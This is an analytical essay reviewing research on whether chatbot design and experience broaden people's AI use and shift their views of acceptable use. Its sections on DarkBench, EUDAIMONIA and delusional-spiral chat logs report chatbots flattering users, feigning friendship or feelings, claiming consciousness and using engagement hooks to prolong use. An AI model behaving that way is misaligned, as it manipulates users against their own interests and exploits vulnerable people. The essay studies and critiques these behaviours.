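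When something happens in none of n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. For the 450 answers about raking, that limit is about 0.7%, far too rare to explain the complaints. On ChatGPT's website, the researcher could still get a teaser on 16 March but not on 17 March. The teasers also seemed to appear in several models at once and then disappear from all of them. A change to the system prompt would explain this pattern better than retraining, because a company can give several models the same instructions on the same day.

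Proactive offers were common even without a system prompt:

| Model | Answers tested | Answers with a proactive offer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

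These models must have learned to make offers in training, since they had no instructions to do so. Hanna's chatbot could therefore have offered to explain her blood test even without a system prompt encouraging it. This doesn't show that any company trained its models to make offers in order to increase use. Raters may have preferred answers with offers, or the example responses may have contained them. But the large difference between OpenAI's models suggests that a developer has considerable control over how often its models make offers.

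The test was informal, and with only 33 answers, the true rate for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 9% to 34%. Another language model sorted the answers and wrongly labelled three as teasers, and the researcher corrected these by hand. The test also didn't compare the same models with and without ChatGPT's system prompt, so some other difference between the website and the bare models could have produced the teasers. The timing comes partly from people's posts, and the researcher calls it speculative. The researcher also accepts that the models' training may have made teasers easy to trigger.

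### How often models use these tactics

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure manipulative behaviour in chatbots. It tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts written to provoke six "dark patterns", which are designs that steer users against their own intentions. Three language models judged the responses.

One of the six patterns was "user retention", which appeared in 77% of responses on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues counted responses in which the chatbot tried to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it was. They didn't measure whether users came back. Because they designed the prompts to bring out this behaviour, the 77% is much higher than one would expect in ordinary use. The result shows how readily those models,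 which are now old, would act as a friend when a prompt encouraged it.

*EUDAIMONIA* tests newer models and relies less on artificial prompts. The researchers took 322 casual opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real people and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had replied to each in an undesirable way, such as by flattering the user or claiming to have feelings. The researchers added 647 messages that language models had rewritten from other WildChat messages, keeping the subject and tone.

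Next, three older models replied to each message. If any of them broke one of nine rules, the researchers added a check for that rule, for a total of 3,147 checks. They then tested 26 models from six companies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main judge. Grok-4.7 had the lowest failure rate, breaking the rule in 13.8% of checks, and Grok-3 had the highest, at 67.3%. Among other recent models, GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% of checks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. These rates don't show how often users would see such behaviour in ordinary use, because every check used a message on which at least one of the three older models had already broken the rule.

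The two Grok models came out only 19 months apart, so a developer can reduce this behaviour quickly. More capable models don't automatically do better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored higher than Grok-4.7 on a general index of ability. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason barely changed its overall rate.

The results for engagement hooks are less certain. Across all the models, Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of the relevant responses, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3%. The lower figure is probably closer to human judgement, because on a small sample Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators in 82.5% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in only 57.5%. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time. When the researchers rephrased users' messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other rule.

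Part of the difficulty may be that the rule is very broad. It covers making users feel guilty for being away, but also friendly phrases such as "Feel free to reach out anytime" and suggestions to try something and report back. A judge could reasonably treat some of these as ordinary politeness.

Engagement hooks often appear later in a conversation. The researchers also collected 229 WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a rule. Of the 273 violations they originally confirmed in these conversations, 126 were engagement hooks. Testing only a model's first reply would miss all of them.

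The main limitation of these tests for studying range of use is that they focus on casual chat. The researchers filtered out requests for writing, editing, programming and factual information, which would have excluded most of Hanna's requests. *EUDAIMONIA* can show whether a chatbot tells a lonely user that it is always there for them, but it provides little evidence of how often a chatbot drafts an email and then offers to choose the caterer.

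### What comes before longer conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as expressions of romantic interest or claims by the chatbot to be conscious. Moore and colleagues then estimated how many more messages usually followed a message with each feature:

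log(messages remaining) = a + b × feature + c × position

Here "feature" is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and "position" is how far through the conversation the message comes. After a message with the feature, e^b times as many messages remain as after a similar one without it. If b were 0.7, for example, about twice as many would remain.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be conscious, exaggerated its abilities or described the user's ideas as very important.

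These are correlations, and the effect could run the other way. A user who is in love with a chatbot might have 200-message conversations with it, while another user asks a quick question and leaves. Romantic messages would then appear almost entirely in the first user's long conversations, even if they did nothing to prolong them. Users and chatbots also influenced each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages.

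The results are even harder to apply to ordinary users because all 19 people in the sample had been harmed, and there was no comparison group of people who had similar conversations without harm. The study gives designers good reason to test whether these behaviours prolong conversations. It can't show whether they lead people to use AI for more things, because it measured the length of conversations and not the variety of tasks.

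### What happens when the product changes

Comparing versions of a product gives better evidence of cause. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for suggested prompts in an Alibaba shopping assistant. The researchers trained a model to write factually sound suggestions that the assistant could answer and that moved the conversation forward, for example by adding a brand or a budget. The model first learned from examples in which users had clicked on a suggestion. The researchers then rewarded it for quality instead of clicks, because people may click on suggestions that turn out to be useless.

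In a live test, the new suggestions raised ChatPV, the company's measure of chat activity, by 6.81% compared with those from another trained model. Orders rose by 8.47% and the value of goods sold by 12.81%. Better suggestions can therefore lead people to use an assistant more and to buy more. Sun and colleagues compared two sets of suggestions, but didn't test what would happen with none. Their training also penalised suggestions outside the scope of the shopping platform, so the model learned to keep people shopping rather than introduce them to other uses.

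A feature can also lengthen conversations without bringing people back. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined about 324,000 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots, using a statistical method designed to separate the effect of response speed from other differences between conversations. When the first answers took about 2.7 times as long, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about 2 percentage points. The study found no clear effect of speed on whether people returned within seven days.

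For later questions in a conversation, the simple correlation suggested that an equally large delay reduced the chance of continuing by 3.7 percentage points. The more careful estimate was 1.6 points, and it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Simple correlations may therefore overstate such effects, and they are often all that researchers have when they study chat logs and usage data.

In the clearest experiment on adding features to a chatbot, the extra features did not increase use as much as developers might hope. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a diet chatbot for seven weeks, and 81 of them completed the trial. The basic version sent fixed messages about the user's food diary. The second used a language model to reword those messages for variety. The third also offered counselling about problems such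 as eating under stress.

| Version | Messages in week 1 | Messages in week 7 | Days used in week 1 | Days used in week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | 23.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Reworded messages | 24.3 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Reworded messages and counselling | 27.8 | 13.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The number of messages people sent fell by more than half in every group, even though the researchers had asked them to use the chatbot at least five times a week and gave them weekly vouchers for taking part. In a separate survey, people had preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time, but rewording made no significant difference to how much people used the chatbot.

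The counselling group used the chatbot on significantly more days than the basic group, but this was the only significant result in nine comparisons of use. If the features had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result. The comparisons overlap, so the exact figure would be different, but one positive result is weak evidence. Li and colleagues don't treat it as proof of a consistent benefit.

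If the effect was real, the trial can't show which feature caused it. The counselling gave people a new kind of problem to bring to the chatbot, but the chatbot also invited them to use it every Friday, which alone may have kept some people coming back. To separate the two, the trial would have needed another group that could use the counselling but received no invitations.

The chatbot was also much more limited than a general assistant. Half of the counselling group had trouble getting it to understand them, and some participants complained that it could do less than ChatGPT. People in the trial could ask only about their diets, whereas Hanna can ask her chatbot about anything else after she accepts one of its offers and likes the result.

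## Do people use AI for more kinds of task the longer they have it?

People who keep using a chatbot continue to try new kinds of task. There is much less evidence that the range of tasks they use it for in a given month grows over time. In a large study that followed individual users of Microsoft's Copilot, that range narrowed.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Hanna's year seems typical by these figures.

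### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI used a classifier to sort each message into one of 53 categories. It then compared the number of categories people had used since opening their accounts with the number they had used in their first 28 days. Someone who had used five categories after four weeks and ten after six months had doubled their count. For the number of messages, OpenAI compared the most recent 28 days with the first 28.

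The message count covers a recent period, so it falls if people lose interest, but the count of categories is cumulative and cannot fall. If Hanna asks for a recipe in February and never again, recipes still count towards her total in July.

The sample was 0.1% of the people who opened accounts between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, and OpenAI followed their activity until 31 May. The sample excluded banned users, people under 18 and anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days. Only people who joined by about the end of November could have reached six months by 31 May, so the headline figures describe users who signed up over less than seven weeks.

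Counting categories can also miss the kind of widening that worries people most. If the classifier grouped choosing a restaurant and confronting a sister under "advice", Hanna's question about the loan would not increase her count.

### A count that can only rise

Suppose Hanna's habits never change. Every month she uses the chatbot for emails and spreadsheets. There are also ten occasional tasks, such as translating a menu or planning a trip, and each has a 20% chance of coming up in any month. She therefore uses the chatbot for four kinds of task in an average month, and the expected number she has tried after m months is:

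kinds tried = 2 + 10 × (1 − 0.8^m)

Here 0.8^m is the chance that a particular occasional task hasn't come up in any of the m months.

| Month | Kinds used that month | Kinds tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 9.4 |

Her total more than doubles, even though she uses the chatbot in June exactly as she did in January. The total would also rise if she had started using it for more kinds of task, so OpenAI's result fits either explanation. OpenAI could distinguish between them by publishing the number of categories people use in each 28-day period, as it already does with the number of messages.

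Classifier errors also add up in a cumulative count. If the classifier mislabelled one message in a hundred, someone who sent 200 messages a month would have 12 wrong labels after six months. Each wrong label in a category the person had never used would permanently add that category to their total.

### Who leaves, and what changes in the meantime

The 50% rise in messages doesn't have this problem, but it depends on whether OpenAI's average includes people who stopped using ChatGPT. Suppose 100 people each send 40 messages in their first month. By the sixth month, 40 have left, 40 still send 40 messages each, and 20 send 100 each. The remaining 60 people send an average of 60 messages, 50% more than at the start. The average across the original 100 is 36, a fall of 10%. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which average it used.

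The people who stay may also have been more adventurous from the start. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied logs from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found that people who worded their early requests in more varied ways used the service for longer. If the same is true of people who try more kinds of task, a sample of six-month users will contain many who were already inclined to explore.

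The product changed too. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, in the middle of the period it studied, and a better model can attract new uses from people whose attitudes haven't changed. In the WildChat logs, users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started to vary their wording again after settling into a routine. Comparing newcomers with long-standing users in the same month would help separate the two explanations. If people who joined in April used the product for as many kinds of task that month as people who had been using it for six months, the change in the product would be a better explanation than experience.

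### Less work and less writing

OpenAI's longer series, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers what people asked for in messages on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that the share of requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over that period, and the share for writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%. The largest topic since March 2025 has been what OpenAI calls practical guidance.

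The fall in work's share of requests is what we would expect if many people, like Hanna, started with emails and went on to ask for advice, but new users alone could also have produced it. The series draws a new sample of messages each month, now a million, and doesn't follow anyone from one month to the next. If everyone who used ChatGPT in July 2024 still made 51.6% of their requests about work, and newcomers made only 20% of theirs about work, the overall share would fall to 32.2% once newcomers were sending 61% of all requests. In September 2026, about three quarters of requests on the Free plan had nothing to do with work, so an influx of free users could easily lower the overall share.

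The share of messages about one kind of task can also fall while their number rises. If Hanna sends 40 messages in January, 20 of them about work, and 100 in October, 25 of them about work, then work has gone from half of her use to a quarter, even though she relies on the chatbot more for work than she did before.

Some work has probably also moved to business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which the series leaves out. If Hanna's employer bought a licence and she moved her supplier emails to it, a much larger share of the use on her personal account would be personal. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that uses of its Claude.ai app had become more diverse, while coding continued to move from the app to more automated workflows. When the biggest use of a product moves elsewhere, the remaining mix looks more varied even if nobody has tried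 anything new.

The size of the shift toward non-work use on ChatGPT is less certain than its direction. In its October 2026 release, OpenAI enlarged the monthly sample from 300,000 messages and revised the figures for earlier months. Rijo notes that an older version of the series had the non-work share passing 70% by June 2025. In the revised version, it was still only 67.8% in September 2026.

### Following the same people

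Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tested this more directly using Microsoft's records for Bing Copilot, the chatbot in its search engine. They followed 11,905 people who started using it between April and September 2024. A language model labelled each conversation with one of nine purposes, such as summarising a text or looking up a fact, and one of thirty subjects. They then divided each person's active days into four equal parts and counted the different purposes and subjects in each part.

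Unlike OpenAI's total, this count restarts each period, so it falls when people drop a use. Between the first and last periods it fell by roughly 10–30% among light, medium and heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson describe this as a shift from exploration to exploitation, in which people try various things at first and then stick with what suits them.

Over six months, simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot tasks, and generating text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most individuals barely changed, so these totals don't show that people were learning to do more with Copilot. The trend came from newcomers who arrived with different habits, and OpenAI's Signals series can't rule out the same explanation for ChatGPT.

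The Copilot result doesn't contradict OpenAI's doubling. Someone who used AI for four kinds of task in January and only three in June, a quarter fewer, would still have tried nine kinds in total by June if they had tried one new kind every month from February.

The Copilot result may not apply directly to assistants in 2026. People who open a chatbot inside a search engine probably want to look something up, and the models of 2024 could do far less than current ones. The researchers also followed people for no more than 50 active days, and their averages could hide opposite changes, with some people's use widening while others' narrowed.

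The same test on WildChat gave a different result. Light and medium users used the chatbot for more purposes and subjects over time, while heavy users showed no significant change. But WildChat identifies users only by internet address. If Hanna's colleague started using the chatbot from the same office connection, the records would show one user with suddenly wider interests. WildChat also attracted unusually skilled users, and some of its traffic came from automated programs.

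Zhu and colleagues looked at WildChat in finer detail. Among 2,032 people who had used it for at least 15 days and 10 conversations, the number of different requests kept rising almost in a straight line:

types of request ≈ 0.645 × conversations + 0.898

After 20 conversations, the average person had made about 14 types of request. These types are based on how similar the texts are, so a complaint to a caterer and a wedding invitation might count as two types even if the user would call both of them emails. Successive requests also became more alike over time, and people settled on two to four ways of wording a request within about five conversations.

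### How trust moves from one task to another

One likely reason people give a chatbot a new kind of task is that it did well at an old one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 240 American adults. Each participant worked with a simulated AI on three tasks in random order, with the AI's accuracy fixed for each: spotting grammatical errors (30%), planning a day's travel (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%). In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

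For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI at the end of one task, they began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. They were also more likely to hand a question to the AI when they expected it to answer correctly, and less likely when they felt confident in their own answer.

If the same figures applied to Hanna, and good email drafts raised her rating of the chatbot from 60 to 90, she would start about 9 to 13 points more optimistic about its advice on her sister. This would raise the odds of her handing the question over to it by roughly 15–25%. Trust that spreads from one task to another could widen her use, but it wouldn't explain a large change by itself.

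A bad experience also carries over, which can narrow use. Participants were slow to correct a wrong impression. They changed their estimates in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for weighing evidence, would require.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as a mistake. That seems too strict, because participants thought all three answers came from the same system, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. Participants also saw the correct answer every time, which is a bigger difference from everyday use. Hanna has no such check on the advice about her sister.

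People may also hand over more to AI just because they have got used to doing so. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 students to answer seven questions about the order of events in short videos and then inspect an answer presented as an AI's. After each question, the students said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar task in future, use it but check it, or leave the task to the AI entirely.

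Chiatti and colleagues found that the odds of students choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each successive question, even after accounting for students' trust in the AI. Between the first question and the seventh, the odds multiplied by about 3.3, though the uncertainty ranges from 1.1 to 9.3. Students' trust showed no similar rise. The researchers can't tell whether students delegated more because they became more comfortable with the AI, learned how the task worked, or got tired. Full delegation remained rare, at 12% of answers.

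All seven questions were of the same kind, so the result is about how much of a task people would hand over, not how many kinds of task they would use AI for. The equivalent for Hanna would be going from editing the chatbot's drafts to sending them unread.

### How users describe it

*Beyond Tools* describes very wide chatbot use among seven heavy users, but doesn't show how common it is. Kim and colleagues picked them from 78 respondents because they had used chatbots for at least 13 of 22 listed tasks and decisions, in both work and private life. Some worried about losing their creativity or ability to solve problems. When the interviewers raised the possibility of cutting back, participants said they planned to maintain or expand their use, including into new areas.

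One doctoral student decided to use a chatbot for more kinds of task, rather than drifting into it. He ranked his tasks, gave administration and coursework to the chatbot, and kept his research for himself. He expected chatbots to get better at solving problems much faster than he would, so he thought it made more sense to improve at using them.

For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. One sign of dependence that respondents described was "acontextual use", the researchers' term for treating a chatbot as the right tool whatever the situation. Respondents wrote about asking it for exercise and skincare routines, relationship help and restaurant suggestions. One said that AI was the first thing they thought of when they had a question.

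The 74 respondents who felt dependent typically said their use had "increased a lot", while the others typically said it had "increased a little". Those who felt dependent also used chatbots more often, but their sessions were not significantly longer. Many said they handed tasks over to save time. One programmer described letting the chatbot write large parts of the code and then reviewing the result, partly because spending hours on a problem alone no longer seemed worthwhile.

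Respondents also rated how 15 design features affected their use. Only the chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings clearly separated those who felt dependent from the rest. This is weak evidence about the other 14 features, because people can't report the influence of a feature they haven't noticed, and few would know that a chatbot's closing offer of help had come from its training. The accounts also come from a single questionnaire, so they rely on people's memories of how their use spread.

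### From practical to personal use

Hanna's question about her sister was a new kind of task and more personal than anything she had asked before. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a month-long trial of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The trial wasn't designed to detect this sort of shift. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of interacting with it and one of three types of conversation.

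Randomly assigning people to different types of conversation is a good way to measure how each type affects them, but it shows little about which types they would have moved towards on their own, because the researchers chose for them.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional and user-made characters. Participants used the app as they liked, and 439 of them responded again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the share who described their relationship with the characters in terms of companionship rose from 52% to 66%.

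Most of this use seems to be in addition to other uses. The share of people who described the chatbot as a tool, assistant or system fell only slightly, from 43.8% to 40.5%, and the number who described several types of use at once rose from 153 to 180.

People who had used the app more intensively in the first survey used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much they did each at the start. This could mean that frequent use leads to personal use. It could also be that some people had fewer friends to talk to throughout, and so both used the app more and gradually came to confide in it.

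Continued heavy use was also associated with lower well-being, and Zhang and colleagues found that less time spent with other people accounted for much of the association. But they measured that time only in the second survey, so they can't show whether users spent less time with people because of the chatbot or turned to it because they already lacked company.

Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and the most intensive users were the least likely to return. Character.AI is also designed for conversation with characters, so a move towards companionship is less surprising there than among people who started by using AI for spreadsheets. No study has yet followed a large group of users like Hanna to see how many end up asking AI about their families.

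### When trying a tool narrows its use

Experience can also teach people what a tool is bad at. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) reports surveys of 124 employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Excel and other office programs. Most had little or no prior experience with it.

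In one trial, participants' average rating of the AI tool's usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62 out of 5. They said before the trial what they expected to use it for, and afterwards what they had used it for. Use for communication and summarising came fairly close to expectations, but fewer people used it for charts and data or for presentations than had expected to. Their intention to keep using it still did not fall. They apparently found it worth having for fewer tasks than they had expected.

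The department had also told staff not to rely on Copilot for engineering, legal or policy decisions without checking its output, so its rules restricted some uses from the start. The averages also hide large changes in both directions. Of the 19 most enthusiastic employees, 68% became less enthusiastic, while 40% of the 35 sceptics became more positive. Part of this change occurs whenever researchers select people with extreme scores and measure them again, because some of those people were only having an unusually good or bad day.

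### Usefulness, learning, habit and design

What happened at the transport department fits the simplest explanation, which is that people use AI for whatever it does well. They would add tasks when they find a tool is good at something new and drop tasks when it disappoints them, so usefulness can explain both the new tasks that ChatGPT users try and the ones that Copilot users drop.

People may also learn better ways to ask and then attempt harder tasks. Anthropic found that more experienced Claude users take on higher-value tasks and get successful answers more often. According to PPC Land, the advantage of people who have used Claude for six months or more remains after accounting for the task, the model, the country and the type of use. But this compares early users with people who joined later, and early users who never got good answers have probably left. On Bing Copilot, people who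 later became heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations, before they had much chance to learn. Task completion rose by no more than about 2% as individuals gained experience.

Habit mostly keeps people using AI for the same tasks. Once Hanna drafts every email with the chatbot, she will probably keep doing so, but that gives her no reason to ask it about a blood test. But some of the young adults described a habit of opening the chatbot whenever a question comes up. That habit can spread to anything they wonder about, including things the chatbot does badly.

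Design is the possible cause of wider use with the strongest evidence, because one company tested it in an experiment. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a general-purpose assistant, were randomly given one of two personas for 18 days. One was warm, empathetic and engaging, and the other was concise and neutral. Both had the same underlying model and capabilities.

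People with the warm persona exchanged 24.2% more messages with the assistant and pursued 12.1% more distinct goals. They also mixed different purposes more within a session. The researchers sorted messages into carrying out tasks, socialising and exploring knowledge, and measured the mix by its entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of messages with each purpose. A session spent entirely on tasks scores 0, and one split equally between tasks and socialising scores 1. The warm persona raised this measure by 5.8%.

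So a company can widen what people do with an assistant by changing only its manner. The effect was modest, and goals rose only half as much as messages, so part of the extra variety may come from conversations being longer. The effect also depended on why people came. Those who opened with a task, as Hanna did, showed no significant change in their first session, but afterwards they started 12.2% more sessions with a task than similar users of the neutral persona. Among people who opened by socialising, the warm persona widened the mix of purposes in the first session, and the number of later sessions that began socially rose by 49.4%. The effect on the mix of purposes grew stronger over the 18 days.

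People given the neutral assistant still pursued about nine tenths as many goals as those given the warm one. Both assistants accepted any request and could make images, videos, slides and reports, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those features from the effect of needs people already had.

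## Do people's views of acceptable AI use change as they use it?

People change their minds in both directions about which uses of AI are acceptable. In the few studies that measured views more than once, people became more accepting of some uses, while their views of others stayed the same or became stricter, even as use grew quickly. No study varied a product's design, so they can't show whether design changes people's views.

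### Three beliefs that surveys often mix

In August Hanna asked a chatbot about her sister's loan, something she would have found odd in January. Any of three beliefs could have changed in between. She may have come to think that the chatbot gives good advice about families, heard that other people ask it such things, or decided that there is nothing wrong with telling it about a private quarrel.

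A best man may think that AI writes excellent wedding speeches, and know that most of his friends would use it, but still believe that he ought to write his own. Only the last of these is his view of appropriate use. If a survey asks only whether he would use AI for a speech, his answer won't show which belief decided it.

Psychologists call what most people do a *descriptive norm* and what most people approve of an *injunctive norm*. A person's own moral view can differ from both, and from the rules. *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (2026), a cross-cultural study of computing students, therefore has separate questions on whether someone who used AI acted unethically and whether the use broke the rules at the respondent's institution.

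### How use or design could change a view

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a clear attitude infer one from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Hanna had probably never formed a view on asking chatbots about family matters, so after doing it once, she may conclude that she is comfortable with it. A proactive offer could start this process, because she can accept it before thinking about whether she wants to. The theory gives less reason to expect a change if she already had firm views, or if her manager had told her to use the chatbot.

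People may also take common practice as permission. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found that how common a behaviour is influences how moral it seems. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a strong correlation between how common people thought a behaviour was and how appropriate they rated it, across 150 combinations of behaviour and situation (r = 0.84). This fits the 2018 finding, but the correlation would also appear if people did what they already thought appropriate.

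Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, tested the effect directly in six studies with 2,671 participants. They asked people about various behaviours, told them that either 20% or 80% of others did each one, and then asked again. People who heard that a behaviour was common became more likely to think that others approved of it. Their own moral judgements changed only a little, if at all. If Hanna learned that all her colleagues check their remarks with a chatbot before the staff meeting, she might expect them to approve of her doing the same without changing her own opinion much.

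Participants changed their beliefs about fairness and social conventions more than their beliefs about harming others. Deutchman and colleagues suggest that people rely more on what others do when they are unsure what is appropriate. *Behavioral contagion on social media* makes a similar point about unfamiliar situations. Many uses of AI are still new enough to be unfamiliar, though neither study tested them.

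A third possibility is that people get used to a series of small steps. Hanna started with an email to a caterer, then one to her doctor's surgery, then an explanation of her blood test. If she judges each request against the previous one, she may never notice how far she has moved since January. The classic evidence is Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's 1966 "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a much larger one later. But people can agree to something without thinking it right, so these experiments are better evidence of what Hanna does than of what she believes.

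Finally, a company can make a use look normal by suggesting that other people do it, for example in an advertisement where someone asks a chatbot about a family row, or in a list of popular questions like the one in the WhatsApp chatbot WaLLM. Deutchman and colleagues cite earlier research which found that telling people what others do can get them to reuse towels. In their own studies, such information changed beliefs most when it contradicted what people expected. An advertisement should therefore have little effect on views of AI-drafted emails, which people already know are common, and more effect on views of uses that people still think are rare.

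### Cheating at home, at work and in a thesis

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. They asked whether using AI counted as cheating in private life, at work and in an academic thesis.

| Judgement | First survey (21 people) | Second survey (36 people) | Third survey (23 people) |
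|---|---|---|---|
| Private use is not cheating | 76.2% | 83.3% | 65.2% |
| Professional use is not cheating | 57.1% | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| Use in a thesis is cheating | 66.7% | 38.9% | 69.6% |

Over the same period, the share of respondents who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, and their average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8. The third group was slightly more permissive than the other two about professional use, but it was as strict as the first group about theses and stricter than both about private use. This is not what we would expect if familiarity steadily loosened people's standards.

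The samples are too small to support most of these comparisons. If each survey had been a separate random sample, the 18-point fall in acceptance of private use would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so there may have been no real change. The 31-point shift back to stricter views on theses has a margin of about 25 points and is harder to attribute to chance. But respondents joined and left between surveys, so the third group may have been stricter from the start. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and present their results as exploratory.

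"Cheating" is also an odd word for private use of AI. Hanna cheats nobody by asking about the loan, but she might think it unwise or disloyal to her sister, and a question about cheating would not capture those objections.

### More use without more approval

Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of surveys at Ulster University in Northern Ireland, reported in *From Novelty to Normalisation*. Each February from 2024 to 2026, they questioned students, doctoral researchers, teaching staff and non-teaching staff. They recruited a new sample each year but let people take part again. They give a total of 1,665 responses, but their counts for the four groups add up to 2,023. The lower figure matches the count without non-teaching staff.

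Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Over the two years, students agreed more strongly that they had experience with AI text tools (up 0.39 points) and that students commonly use these tools for coursework (up 0.48 points).

Their approval did not rise in the same way. Students' agreement that AI has value in education fell by about a quarter of a point, and they became less convinced that people use it in education for "good and helpful reasons". In all three years, every group generally agreed that completing coursework with AI text tools was inconsistent with the university's integrity policies. Nearly half of respondents strongly disagreed that they trusted AI to mark assignments and about 10% agreed, with no significant change in any group. That question combines two of the three beliefs, since a student might distrust AI marking because they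 think it is inaccurate or because they think a person should read their work.

The survey's closest measure of views on appropriate use was agreement that students "should be restricted from using AI for coursework". Average ratings stayed near the middle of the scale throughout. Doctoral researchers' support for restrictions fell by half a point. Students' support changed by about a quarter of a point, but the paper reports a rise in its results section and a fall in its discussion. Unless the researchers clear this up, the survey can't show whether students became more or less permissive on this point.

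### Five years with Chinese painters

In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed a single group for longer. They recruited 17 Chinese digital painters in 2021, 13 of whom remained in 2025, and gave them a questionnaire and an interview each year. The painters rated statements from 0 to 10.

| Average rating | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
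| Positive about applying AI to creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright and authorship need clarifying | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

The painters had their first real contact with image generators between 2021 and 2022, and it made them more hostile. They used the tools slightly more, but many called the images garbage or soulless. Their attitude improved dramatically over the next two years.

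Much of that improvement probably came from a change in what they thought AI could do. Their average rating of AI's ability to reproduce artistic style or expression rose from 0.33 in 2022 to 6.43 in 2024, when image generators also got much better. Peers mattered too, as painters described colleagues sending AI drafts to group chats and clients asking why they hadn't used AI. By 2023, one painter said of AI drawings in her group, "Nobody finds it strange anymore."

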